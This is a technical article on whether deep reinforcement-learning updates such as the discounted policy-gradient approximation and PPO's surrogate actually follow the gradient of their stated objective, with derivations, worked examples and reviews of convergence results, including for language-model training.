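# Whether deep reinforcement-learning algorithms optimise their stated objective

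## What it means for an algorithm to optimise an objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the program's actions. Researchers have used it to play Atari games, make simulated robots walk and, more recently, train large language models. A paper that introduces a new algorithm usually states an objective, most often the expected sum of rewards, and then gives an update, the rule for changing the network's parameters after each batch of experience. For many of the best-known algorithms, the update is not the gradient of the stated objective, though readers naturally assume that it is a way to increase that objective. Describing what the update does instead takes some care.

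### Rewards, returns and two objectives

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. In an Atari game the state is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the number of points just scored. An episode is one complete game, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

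A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Learning consists of changing the policy's parameters $\theta$, which in a deep network are its weights. The policy is deliberately random because the agent has to try actions to find out what they yield.

Since chance enters through both the policy and the environment, returns differ from one episode to the next, and the objective has to be an average. The undiscounted objective is the expected return,

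$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} r_t\Big].$$

The discounted objective gives later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward received 100 steps into the episode counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and one received after 500 steps counts for less than 1 per cent.

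Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, describe these as the two objectives that papers on episodic tasks most commonly state, and they remark that the discounted one matches few real tasks. That seems right, because someone who trains an agent on a game usually cares about the final score, and late points count as much as early ones. Discounting is attractive for a practical reason. Many other things happen between an action and a distant reward, so the action's effect on that reward is hard to estimate, and a shorter horizon makes the estimates less noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, therefore took $J$ as the goal and treated $\gamma$ as a setting of the algorithm that reduces variance but introduces some bias. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) follows the same convention.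 Other papers put $\gamma$ into the objective itself but present much the same algorithm.

### The gradient and its outer discount factor

The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $J$ with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, and gradient ascent repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$ with a small step size $\alpha$. The agent cannot compute this vector directly, because it has no formula for how the environment produces rewards.

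Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate it from experience. Take the simplest case, with a single state, one action and an immediate reward $r(a)$. The expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

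$$\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the agent samples. The agent can therefore act, observe the reward and move $\theta$ along $r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$, and on average this step follows the gradient. This equation is the score-function identity ("score" is the statistician's name for $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$), and Williams called the algorithms based on it REINFORCE.

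Episodes with many steps need a little more. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish on differentiation. What remains is one score per time step, multiplied by the return. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and those terms average to zero, which leaves each score with the rewards from its own time step onwards. For the discounted objective these are

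$$\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots = \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\big).$$

The bracket is the return discounted from step $t$. Its expected value, given the state and the action at that step, is the action value $Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)$. The factor $\gamma^t$ in front of the bracket is the outer discount factor, and it accounts for the time between the start of the episode and step $t$. Putting the pieces together gives the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for the discounted objective:

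$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Sutton and colleagues included $\gamma^t$ in a discounted weighting of the states the agent visits, whereas *DIA* (2026), a paper on diffusion policies, writes the factor explicitly. Changing $\theta$ also changes which states the agent reaches, but the policy gradient theorem needs no separate term for that effect, which makes the gradient practical to estimate from samples.

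Most code computes something slightly different:

$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Schulman and colleagues called this expression the discounted approximation to the policy gradient. It keeps the discounts inside $Q_\gamma$ but omits the outer $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action at step 300 has a weight of about 0.05 in the true gradient of $J_\gamma$ and 1 in the approximation.

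The factor $\gamma^t$ is easy to omit. An agent running its policy meets late states as often as they occur, so an average over visited states includes the factor only if the programmer multiplies by it. Thomas (2012), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identified the omission in a family of algorithms whose designers had presented their updates as unbiased. He also found that including the factor makes the updates decay rapidly towards zero as an episode goes on, so the agent makes poor use of its data. Nota and Thomas later examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable-Baselines, a popular open-source library, and found that none explicitly applied the factor. OpenAI's documentation page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* openly describes the practice of using discounted advantages in an otherwise undiscounted formula.

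Whether this is an error depends on the stated objective. The approximation lacks the outer factor needed for the gradient of $J_\gamma$. For the gradient of $J$, it weights the time steps correctly but should not include the discounts inside $Q_\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the approximation and both gradients coincide. Papers still state $J_\gamma$ as the objective and wrongly present the approximation as its exact gradient. For example, *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients* (2025) starts from the discounted objective and gives a general gradient formula without the outer factor. The formula is correct if the weight on each score is the discounted return of the whole episode, but not if it is the discounted advantage, which the paper also lists as a valid choice.

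### Critics, advantages and baselines

Practical algorithms rarely use $Q_\gamma$ in its raw form. The value function $V_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ under the current policy. The agent does not know it, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the rewards that the agent collects. The advantage

$$A_\gamma(s, a) = Q_\gamma(s, a) - V_\gamma(s)$$

measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

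Replacing $Q_\gamma$ with $A_\gamma$ does not alter the expected update. For any number $b(s)$ that does not depend on the sampled action, $\sum_a b(s)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$, because the probabilities always sum to one. Such a number is called a baseline, and the value function is the usual choice. Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the updates. If two actions have returns of 100 and 101, then without a baseline every sample raises the probability of the action taken, and the policy comes to favour the better action only through the small difference between large updates. With a baseline of 100.5, every sample moves the policy towards the better action.

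An inaccurate critic does not bias the update when it serves only as a baseline. Most implementations also use the critic's estimates in place of rewards later in the episode, and errors in those estimates do bias the update. The generalized advantage estimator of Schulman and colleagues has a setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that controls how much it relies on the critic for later rewards. It computes the sum $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ and $V$ is the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, and at $\lambda = 0$ the estimator uses one observed reward and relies on the critic for everything after it.

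### A language model as the agent

The same terms apply to training language models. The model receives a prompt $x$ and samples a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the tokens sampled so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. In mathematics or programming, the only reward comes after the response is complete, when a checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. The reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails.

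Lee and Ryu (2025) point out in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* that recent work of this kind sets $\gamma = 1$. Omitting the outer factor is then harmless, since $\gamma^t = 1$ at every step. But most of the existing convergence theory assumes $\gamma < 1$, so some of the mathematics had to be reworked. Lee and Ryu proved a policy gradient theorem for undiscounted tasks without a fixed time limit, assuming that expected returns are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. Language models meet the second condition in principle, because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

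When rewards are either 0 or 1, the objective $J(\theta)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly, averaged over prompts. If the checker instead gives marks between 0 and 1, each mark can be converted to a pass or a fail by flipping a biased coin whose probability of a pass equals the mark. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) uses this to show that maximising the probability of success and maximising the expected mark are the same problem.

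Suppose the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and the update uses that success rate as the baseline. A correct response then has an advantage of $3/4$ and a wrong one an advantage of $-1/4$, and every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. This update is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J$, so any bias has to come from what designers add, such as clipping, penalties and rescaled advantages.

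### Three meanings of "optimises"

An algorithm's expected update at a given $\theta$ is the average change it makes to the parameters, taken over random samples. When a paper claims that its algorithm optimises $J$, the strictest reading is that the expected update equals the gradient of $J$ times a positive constant. Williams proved this for REINFORCE when all the weights share one learning rate.

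If each weight has its own learning rate, his theorem guarantees only that the inner product of the expected update with $\nabla J$ is positive wherever the gradient is not zero. Such an update is an ascent direction for $J$, meaning that a small enough step along it raises $J$, though it is usually not the direction of fastest increase. (Deep-learning optimisers such as Adam also scale each parameter's step separately, but the question of whether an update is a gradient normally concerns the vector passed to the optimiser.) Convergence proofs require slightly more. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives a version in which an update $s$ must satisfy $\nabla J \cdot s \ge c_1 \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$ and $\lVert s \rVert \le c_2 \lVert \nabla J \rVert$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Together, these conditions prevent the update from being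 arbitrarily close to perpendicular to the gradient or arbitrarily large relative to it.

A two-parameter task from Nota and Thomas shows that an update can be an ascent direction for an objective without being its gradient. The agent has to make two correct choices in a row. A wrong first choice ends the episode with nothing, and a correct second choice earns a reward of 1. The first choice is correct with probability $p_1 = \sigma(\theta_1)$ and the second with probability $p_2 = \sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ has slope $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$. The reward arrives one step after the start, so $J = p_1 p_2$ and $J_\gamma = \gamma p_1 p_2$. The gradients and the discounted approximation are

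$$\nabla J = \big(p_1(1-p_1)p_2,\;\; p_1 p_2(1-p_2)\big), \qquad \nabla J_\gamma = \gamma\, \nabla J,$$

$$F_\gamma = \big(\gamma\, p_1(1-p_1)p_2,\;\; p_1 p_2(1-p_2)\big).$$

In $F_\gamma$ the first component keeps its $\gamma$, because from the first state the reward is one step away. The second component has lost the outer factor that it carries in $\nabla J_\gamma$. Now set $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. The gradient of $J$ is $(1/8, 1/8)$ and the approximation is $(1/16, 1/8)$, about 18 degrees away from it. A step along the approximation with $\alpha = 1$ still raises the chance of success from 0.25 to about 0.274. The inner product is positive at every $\theta$ as long as $\gamma > 0$, and the stricter condition holds too, with $c_1 = \gamma$ and $c_2 = 1$. So in this task the discounted approximation always climbs both objectives and is the gradient of neither. (Nota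 and Thomas built the task to prove something stronger, that the approximation can fail to be the gradient of any function.)

"Optimises $J$" can also mean that training ends at parameters that maximise $J$. Neither property of the individual steps implies this. Under conditions on smoothness, noise and step sizes, the standard guarantee for stochastic gradient ascent is that the gradient tends to zero, which can happen at a poor local optimum. Noise can also lead training to a poor result. Williams discusses a simple learner with two actions. The learner's expected motion is always towards the better action, but it has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. He compares it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can be absorbed on the left even if it drifts to the right. If the rewards are always positive, a REINFORCE learner without a baseline runs the same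 risk, while a baseline between the two possible rewards makes every step move towards the better action. The two versions have the same expected update, so the expected update alone does not determine where a run ends.

An algorithm can also reach the maximum of $J$ without following its gradient. In the two-choice task, both components of $F_\gamma$ are positive everywhere, so if the agent follows the exact expected update with a constant step size, $p_1$ and $p_2$ both tend to 1, which is the best possible outcome under either objective.

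Researchers in deep reinforcement learning take three broad views of updates that differ from the gradient of the stated objective. The first is that such an update is an imperfect estimate of that gradient, so training still increases the stated objective, more or less directly. The second is that the update is the gradient of a different function, which one can write down, and training increases that function instead. The third is that no single function has a gradient equal to the expected update everywhere, so one has to study the update's behaviour directly.

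One author may well hold different views of different updates. Nota and Thomas proved that the discounted approximation can lack a potential, but they add that this does not prevent algorithms such as PPO from following the gradient of a surrogate objective, a function that the algorithm builds from a fixed batch of data. Two views can also apply to the same formula. Nota later analysed the discounted approximation as a biased estimate of $\nabla J$ whose error shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which is compatible with the earlier proof.

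## The view that practical updates approximate the stated objective

Many researchers treat the gap between an update and the gradient of the stated objective as one more estimation error. Deep reinforcement learning already has many such errors, because agents learn from samples and rely on imperfect critics, and on this view another does little harm if it stays small. The gap commonly arises in two ways. The discounted approximation omits the outer factor $\gamma^t$, and algorithms such as PPO take several steps on data from an earlier version of the policy. In both cases there are proofs that the error vanishes as some setting of the algorithm approaches a limit, but practitioners often work far from that limit.

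### Discounting to reduce noise

Defenders of the discounted approximation usually take the undiscounted return, or the average reward per step, as the goal. In 2001 Baxter and Bartlett estimated the gradient of the average reward using a discount parameter that trades bias against variance. The same year, Kakade bounded the loss of average reward that such discounting can cause. The bound depends on the discount factor and on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. Schulman and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to deep networks.

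Discounting reduces the noise in the return. As a simple model, suppose that each reward has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and that 1000 steps of the episode remain. The undiscounted return then has a variance of $1000\sigma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the variance is $\sigma^2(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)$, or about $50\sigma^2$, so the agent needs about a twentieth of the data to estimate an action's effect with the same precision. Nota also mentions an argument from the literature that discounting limits the damage from a critic's errors.

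The drawback is that at $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards 500 steps away have almost no weight. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases their weight to 0.61, but in the model above it also raises the variance to about $430\sigma^2$.

### The error as one term of a product rule

Nota derived an exact expression for the bias, with the undiscounted return $J$ as the goal. The derivation assumes a finite number of states and a time limit on episodes. It starts from the fact that a discounted value equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. The expected reward at step $t$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[V_\gamma(s_t) - \gamma V_\gamma(s_{t+1})]$. Adding these up over an episode, each $V_\gamma(s_t)$ appears once with a coefficient of 1 and once, from the step before, with a coefficient of $-\gamma$. Only $V_\gamma(s_0)$ has no step before it. Hence, for any $\gamma$,

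$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[V_\gamma(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} V_\gamma(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s d_\gamma(s)\, V_\gamma(s),$$

$$d_\gamma(s) = \Pr(s_0 = s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(s_t = s).$$

So the undiscounted return is a weighted sum of discounted values. Both the weights and the values depend on the policy, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d_\gamma(s)\, \nabla V_\gamma(s) + \sum_s V_\gamma(s)\, \nabla d_\gamma(s).$$

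Nota and Thomas had already shown that the first sum is exactly the discounted approximation $F_\gamma$. The practical update thus includes the policy's effect on the discounted value of each state and omits its effect on how often the agent gets there. Since the policy has no influence on the starting state, the omitted sum is

$$\nabla J - F_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\, \nabla \sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(s_t = s).$$

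In the two-choice task from the previous section, the starting state has a discounted value of $\gamma p_1 p_2$. The agent reaches the second state, whose value is $p_2$, with probability $p_1$. The weighted sum is $\gamma p_1p_2 + (1-\gamma)p_1p_2 = p_1p_2$, as it should be. The omitted term, $(1-\gamma)p_2\nabla p_1$, is the missing part of the first choice's credit for leading to the second state. At $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$, omitting this term turned the update 18 degrees away from the gradient when $\gamma = 1/2$, but the angle is only 0.3 degrees when $\gamma = 0.99$.

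The error can be large even when $1-\gamma$ is small, because the quantity that $1-\gamma$ multiplies grows with the length of the episode. If the first choice leads to a reward $n$ steps later, the update gives that choice only $\gamma^n$ of the credit it should have. The loss, $1-\gamma^n$, is roughly $n(1-\gamma)$ for small $n$, but it reaches 99 per cent when $n = 500$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Nota bounds the error by $1-\gamma$ times a constant that includes the number of states, the largest possible return and the sensitivity of state visits to the parameters. The proof's estimate of that sensitivity grows exponentially with episode length, and Nota describes the estimate as crude.

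The bias is reliably small when episodes are much shorter than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. But discounting removes little noise in such short episodes, because the discounted and undiscounted returns are nearly the same. When discounting removes a lot of noise, the bias can be large.

Nota avoids this bias by changing $\gamma$ during training. Update $i$ uses a step size $\alpha_i$ and a discount factor $\gamma_i$. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and $1-\gamma_i$ must shrink at least as fast as the step size. With $\alpha_i = 1/i$, for example, $\gamma_i$ could be $1 - 1/i$, which is 0.99 at the hundredth update and 0.9999 at the ten-thousandth. Then $J(\theta_i)$ converges and $\nabla J(\theta_i)$ tends to zero. Nota describes this as convergence to the optimal policy, but the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, and it covers exact expected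 updates without sampling noise. The schedule also loses the benefit of discounting as training proceeds. Most practitioners keep $\gamma$ fixed, usually at 0.99 or 0.995, so the bias remains.

The limit $\gamma \to 1$ can cause another problem in tasks without a time limit. Lee and Ryu give an example in which an agent can stay where it is indefinitely with a reward of 0, or leave with a reward of $-1$. If it leaves with some small probability $p$ at each step, its undiscounted value is $-1$, because it will leave eventually. At $p = 0$ the value jumps to 0. The discounted value changes smoothly, and is about $-0.5$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. Nota's time limit rules out such cases. Lee and Ryu deal with them by requiring every action to keep a minimum probability, and they prove that the jump cannot occur at an optimal policy if rewards are never negative. This result covers language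 models that receive a reward of either 0 or 1 per response.

### Taking the discounted return as the goal

Papers that state $J_\gamma$ as their objective need a separate defence. For this objective, leaving out the factor weights states wrongly, because the update counts all visits equally whereas the true gradient discounts later ones. In *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, He and Duan (2025) asked how much this difference matters.

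In the tabular case it does not change the final result. A tabular policy has a separate parameter for every combination of state and action, and with the usual softmax form the update changes $\theta_{s,a}$ by

$$\eta\, w(s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A_\gamma(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $w(s)$ the weight on the state. A wrong weight makes the step in that state too large or too small, but as long as it is positive, better actions still gain probability and worse ones lose it. Wang and colleagues proved that the biased update reaches the global maximum of $J_\gamma$, assuming exact updates and a positive probability of starting in every state.

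They also compared how fast the two updates converge on tasks with a single best action in each state. Under either update, the shortfall from the optimum eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of steps. The ratio of the two shortfalls is exactly the average, over states, of the discounted visit frequency divided by the undiscounted one under the optimal policy. Which update ends up closer to the optimum depends on where episodes begin. In a two-state example with $\gamma = 0.7$, the agent spends 80 per cent of its time in one state whatever it does. The biased update ends up with 0.775 times the error of the exact one if the agent almost always starts in that state, and 1.94 times the error if it almost always starts in the other. Global convergence may also take a very long time under either update. On some tasks, exact softmax policy gradients need a number of steps that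 grows faster than exponentially with the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

*Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) proves convergence to the optimum without the requirement about starting states. The proof covers an agent that collects data with a different policy from the one it is improving and does not correct for the difference in visited states. As training lengthens, a policy drawn at random from the second half of training falls short of the optimum by an amount that tends to zero, with a probability that tends to one. However, this algorithm is also tabular, and it includes an extra term, which fades over time, to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early.

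For other kinds of policy, Wang and colleagues have only bounds. Suppose that, whatever the policy and the starting state, an episode ends within $m$ steps with probability at least $q$. The total difference between the discounted and undiscounted state frequencies is then at most

$$\frac{2m}{q}(1-\gamma).$$

The gradient error is also proportional to $1-\gamma$, and with small enough steps the squared norm of the true gradient (rescaled so that the state weights sum to one) repeatedly falls to order $(1-\gamma)^2$. But two sets of frequencies can differ by at most 2 in total, so the first bound is informative only if $m/q$ is below $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $m/q$ is an upper limit on the average episode length, episodes must again be short compared with the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a game with an even chance of ending within 500 steps gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because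 it exceeds 2.

Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks on three tasks, including Acrobot, a standard benchmark in which the agent swings a two-link pendulum until its free end reaches a target height. The policy and the critic each had two hidden layers of 512 units. Each round of training collected 8192 steps of experience and passed over them once in batches of 512, using plain stochastic gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Over ten random seeds, they compared the usual update with a corrected one that multiplies each step's contribution by $\gamma^t$ and rescales the weights. The closer $\gamma$ was to 1, the more similar the two learning curves were, and the difference between the two gradient estimates generally shrank too. At lower values of $\gamma$, the uncorrected update could learn faster, although on a cliff-walking task the corrected one sometimes improved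 sooner at the start. These results fit the theory, but they do not show whether the bias is merely harmless or actually helps learning. If the uncorrected update learns faster because it makes more use of late steps, then describing it as a slightly inaccurate version of $\nabla J_\gamma$ leaves out part of why it works.

### The surrogate objective

Collecting experience is slow, so TRPO (trust region policy optimization), PPO and their descendants take larger or repeated steps on each batch of data. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and the policy gradient theorem does not apply. These algorithms instead maximise a surrogate objective. The argument for it begins with an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let $\pi$ be the old policy, which collected the data, and $\pi'$ any new one. Then

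$$J_\gamma(\pi') - J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t A^{\pi}_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here the actions come from the new policy, but the advantages are those of the old one. The identity holds because each advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi_\gamma(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi_\gamma(s_t)$. In the weighted sum, all the values cancel except the first, which leaves the new policy's discounted return minus $V^\pi_\gamma(s_0)$, whose average is the old policy's return.

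The right-hand side requires episodes from the new policy, which the agent does not have. The surrogate replaces them with episodes from the old one:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J_\gamma(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t\, \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\, A^{\pi}_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The fraction is the probability ratio. It corrects exactly for the new policy's different choices in a given state, but not for the different states the new policy will visit. Correcting for those would require multiplying each term by a second factor, the probability of being in $s_t$ at step $t$ under the new policy divided by the same probability under the old. Most agents cannot compute this state-distribution correction, and the surrogate sets it to 1.

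Omitting the change in state visits does not affect the surrogate's gradient at the old policy $\pi$. In the exact identity, step $t$ contributes a sum over states of the new policy's visit probability times its average advantage there. By the product rule, the derivative of this sum has one term for the change in visits and one for the change in actions. When $\pi' = \pi$, the term for visits vanishes, because a policy's average advantage relative to itself is zero in every state. The remaining term is the gradient of the surrogate, so the surrogate and the return agree to first order at the old policy, meaning in both value and gradient. The discounted approximation also omits the derivative of the state visits, but there the derivative multiplies values, which do not average to zero, so the omitted term does not cancel.

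Away from the old policy, the error grows with the square of the change. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the new policy has moved between actions in any state, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest advantage in absolute value. The new policy's average advantage in any state is then at most $2\Delta A_{\max}$. Now imagine two agents, one following each policy, whose random choices are matched so that they act differently with probability at most $\Delta$ per step. By step $t$ they have parted with probability at most $t\Delta$, so their state probabilities differ by at most $2t\Delta$ in total. The surrogate's error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4t\Delta^2 A_{\max}$. Summing over steps with the weights $\gamma^t$ gives

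$$J_\gamma(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta^2.$$

This is the bound behind TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in 2015. They stated it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The largest KL divergence over states is at least $\Delta^2$. The right-hand side of the bound equals $J_\gamma(\pi)$ when the policy does not change. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every step could therefore never lower the true return, which is the strongest guarantee any argument gives the approximation view.

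The guarantee applies only to very small steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is about $39{,}600\, A_{\max}\Delta^2$, while the surrogate can predict a gain of at most $200\, A_{\max}\Delta$. The gain can exceed the penalty only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.005, so the update can move no more than half a percentage point of probability in any state. In practice, TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence, typically to 0.01, and a state with that divergence can have a $\Delta$ of up to 0.07. PPO replaces the limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to push the probability ratio outside a set range. In both algorithms the surrogate still agrees with the true objective to first order, but improvement is no longer guaranteed. Standard code also drops the $\gamma^t$ from the surrogate, which adds the error of the discounted approximation.

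### Measuring the dropped correction

A worst-case bound may be far too pessimistic, so direct measurements are valuable. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, found that they are possible when a language model writes a response. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the state-distribution correction equals the product of the probability ratios of all earlier tokens, which PPO computes anyway. Where several routes lead to the same state, the product is still right on average, but noisier.

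Siboni ran an exact test by summing over all 4096 possible sequences of six symbols from an alphabet of four. The old policy was nearly uniform, and the new one was the same policy with random noise added to its parameters, which produced KL divergences from 0.00004 to 0.33. In a version of the task where the first symbol determined which later symbols earned rewards, the surrogate's bias in predicting the improvement grew from about $-5\times10^{-7}$ to $-0.005$ as the policies moved apart. The cosine between its gradient and the true gradient fell from 1.000 to 0.951, an angle of 18 degrees. With the full correction, the bias was zero up to rounding error and the cosine stayed at 1, but at the largest divergence the variance was 2.7 times PPO's.

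When only the last symbol earned a reward, the cosine at the largest divergence was much worse, at 0.20 (an angle of 78 degrees), even though the bias in the predicted improvement stayed around 0.0002. Evidently, an estimate of how much the policy has improved can be nearly correct while the estimated direction for the next update is poor. The true gradient gives earlier symbols credit for leading to positions where the updated policy does well, and the surrogate has no term for this. The full correction was not an easy solution either, because its variance was about ten times PPO's.

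| Method, last-symbol reward, KL about 0.33 | Mean squared error of predicted improvement | Cosine with true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's surrogate, no correction | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| Correction raised to the power 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| Full correction | 2.90 | 1.00 |

A divergence of 0.33 is over thirty times the usual limit in TRPO, so the practical question is how far policies drift between batches. This drift varied enormously between Siboni's experiments. In a factory-scheduling task with published settings, the logarithm of the correction had a variance of about 0.00003 over a whole episode. That left almost nothing to correct, and PPO with a correction beat ordinary PPO in 4 of 60 paired comparisons. In a trial with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model filling in six fields of a record, the corresponding variance was about 10.

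On that second task, where the reward depended on the first and last fields together, the error slowed learning without changing its outcome. A weak version of the correction, with the product raised to the power 0.1, increased the average success rate by 6.7 percentage points between the second and eighth updates. The corrected version was ahead in all 16 pairs of runs, but by the twentieth update both methods succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. The outcome did differ when a small transformer was trained from scratch on a similar artificial task. PPO solved that task in 7 of 10 runs, and the weakly corrected version solved it in all 10. In the failed runs, PPO settled early on a wrong first symbol and then found no more rewards to learn from. Ten runs are too few to say how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, and no guarantee about a single step would rule it out.

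### PPO with a learned critic

The surrogate's derivation assumes exact advantages, but PPO estimates them with a critic that is still learning. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the policy and critic together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They write that earlier proofs either treated the advantage error as an unexplained bias or studied a variant of PPO with a different policy update. The version they analysed includes clipping, a critic that learns from observed returns, and repeated use of each batch.

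The result is an upper bound on the average squared norm of $\nabla J_\gamma$ during training (with $J_\gamma$ divided by the episode length). Part of the bound shrinks as the number of updates grows. The rest remains regardless of the number of updates, and comes from noise, reused data, policy drift, clipping and the critic's errors. The critic and the policy can also amplify each other's errors, by a factor that depends on the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the critic's. This amplification is mild if the policy learns slowly compared with the critic, and disappears when $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

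A suitable schedule can drive all the floors to zero. The learning rates and the permitted KL divergence must fall, and the batches must grow, as the total number of updates $T$ increases. The average squared gradient is then of order $T^{-2/5}$. Halving this average requires nearly six times as many updates and, because the batches are also larger, about eleven times as many episodes.

For fixed settings the floor is high. Let $G$ be the largest norm of the score $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, $H$ the episode length, $\epsilon$ the clipping range and $\kappa$ the permitted KL divergence from the policy that collected the data. Drift and clipping together contribute at least

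$$32\, G^2 A_{\max}^2\, \kappa\, \big[(1+\sqrt{H})^2 + (1 + 1/\epsilon)^2\big].$$

With episodes of 1000 steps, a clipping range of 0.2 and $\kappa = 0.01$, this comes to about $350\, G^2A_{\max}^2$. The squared gradient can hardly exceed $G^2A_{\max}^2$ anyway, and $\kappa$ would have to be below about 0.00003 to improve on that trivial limit. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are conservative. Their experiments used small tabular tasks to illustrate the mechanisms and did not test the predicted rate. Their theorem shows that PPO approaches a stationary point of the stated objective when every source of error is made small together, but it gives little indication of how close PPO comes at ordinary settings.

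### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The tabular proofs fail for neural networks because networks share parameters across states. In a table, a wrong weight on one state cannot affect any other. In a network, an update that raises the probability of an action in one state may also raise it in states where that action is a mistake, and the weights on the states then determine the direction of the update. Suppose that a single parameter sets the probability of action A in two states. In the first, at the start of the episode, A earns 1 and B earns nothing. In the second, 100 steps later, B earns 2 and A earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later reward is worth 0.73 at the start, so $J_\gamma$ favours A. The discounted approximation counts the two rewards as 1 and 2, so it moves towards B. In this case its direction is exactly that of the gradient of the undiscounted $J$ and opposite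 to that of the gradient of $J_\gamma$. Whether the update is a good approximation therefore depends on which objective the paper states.

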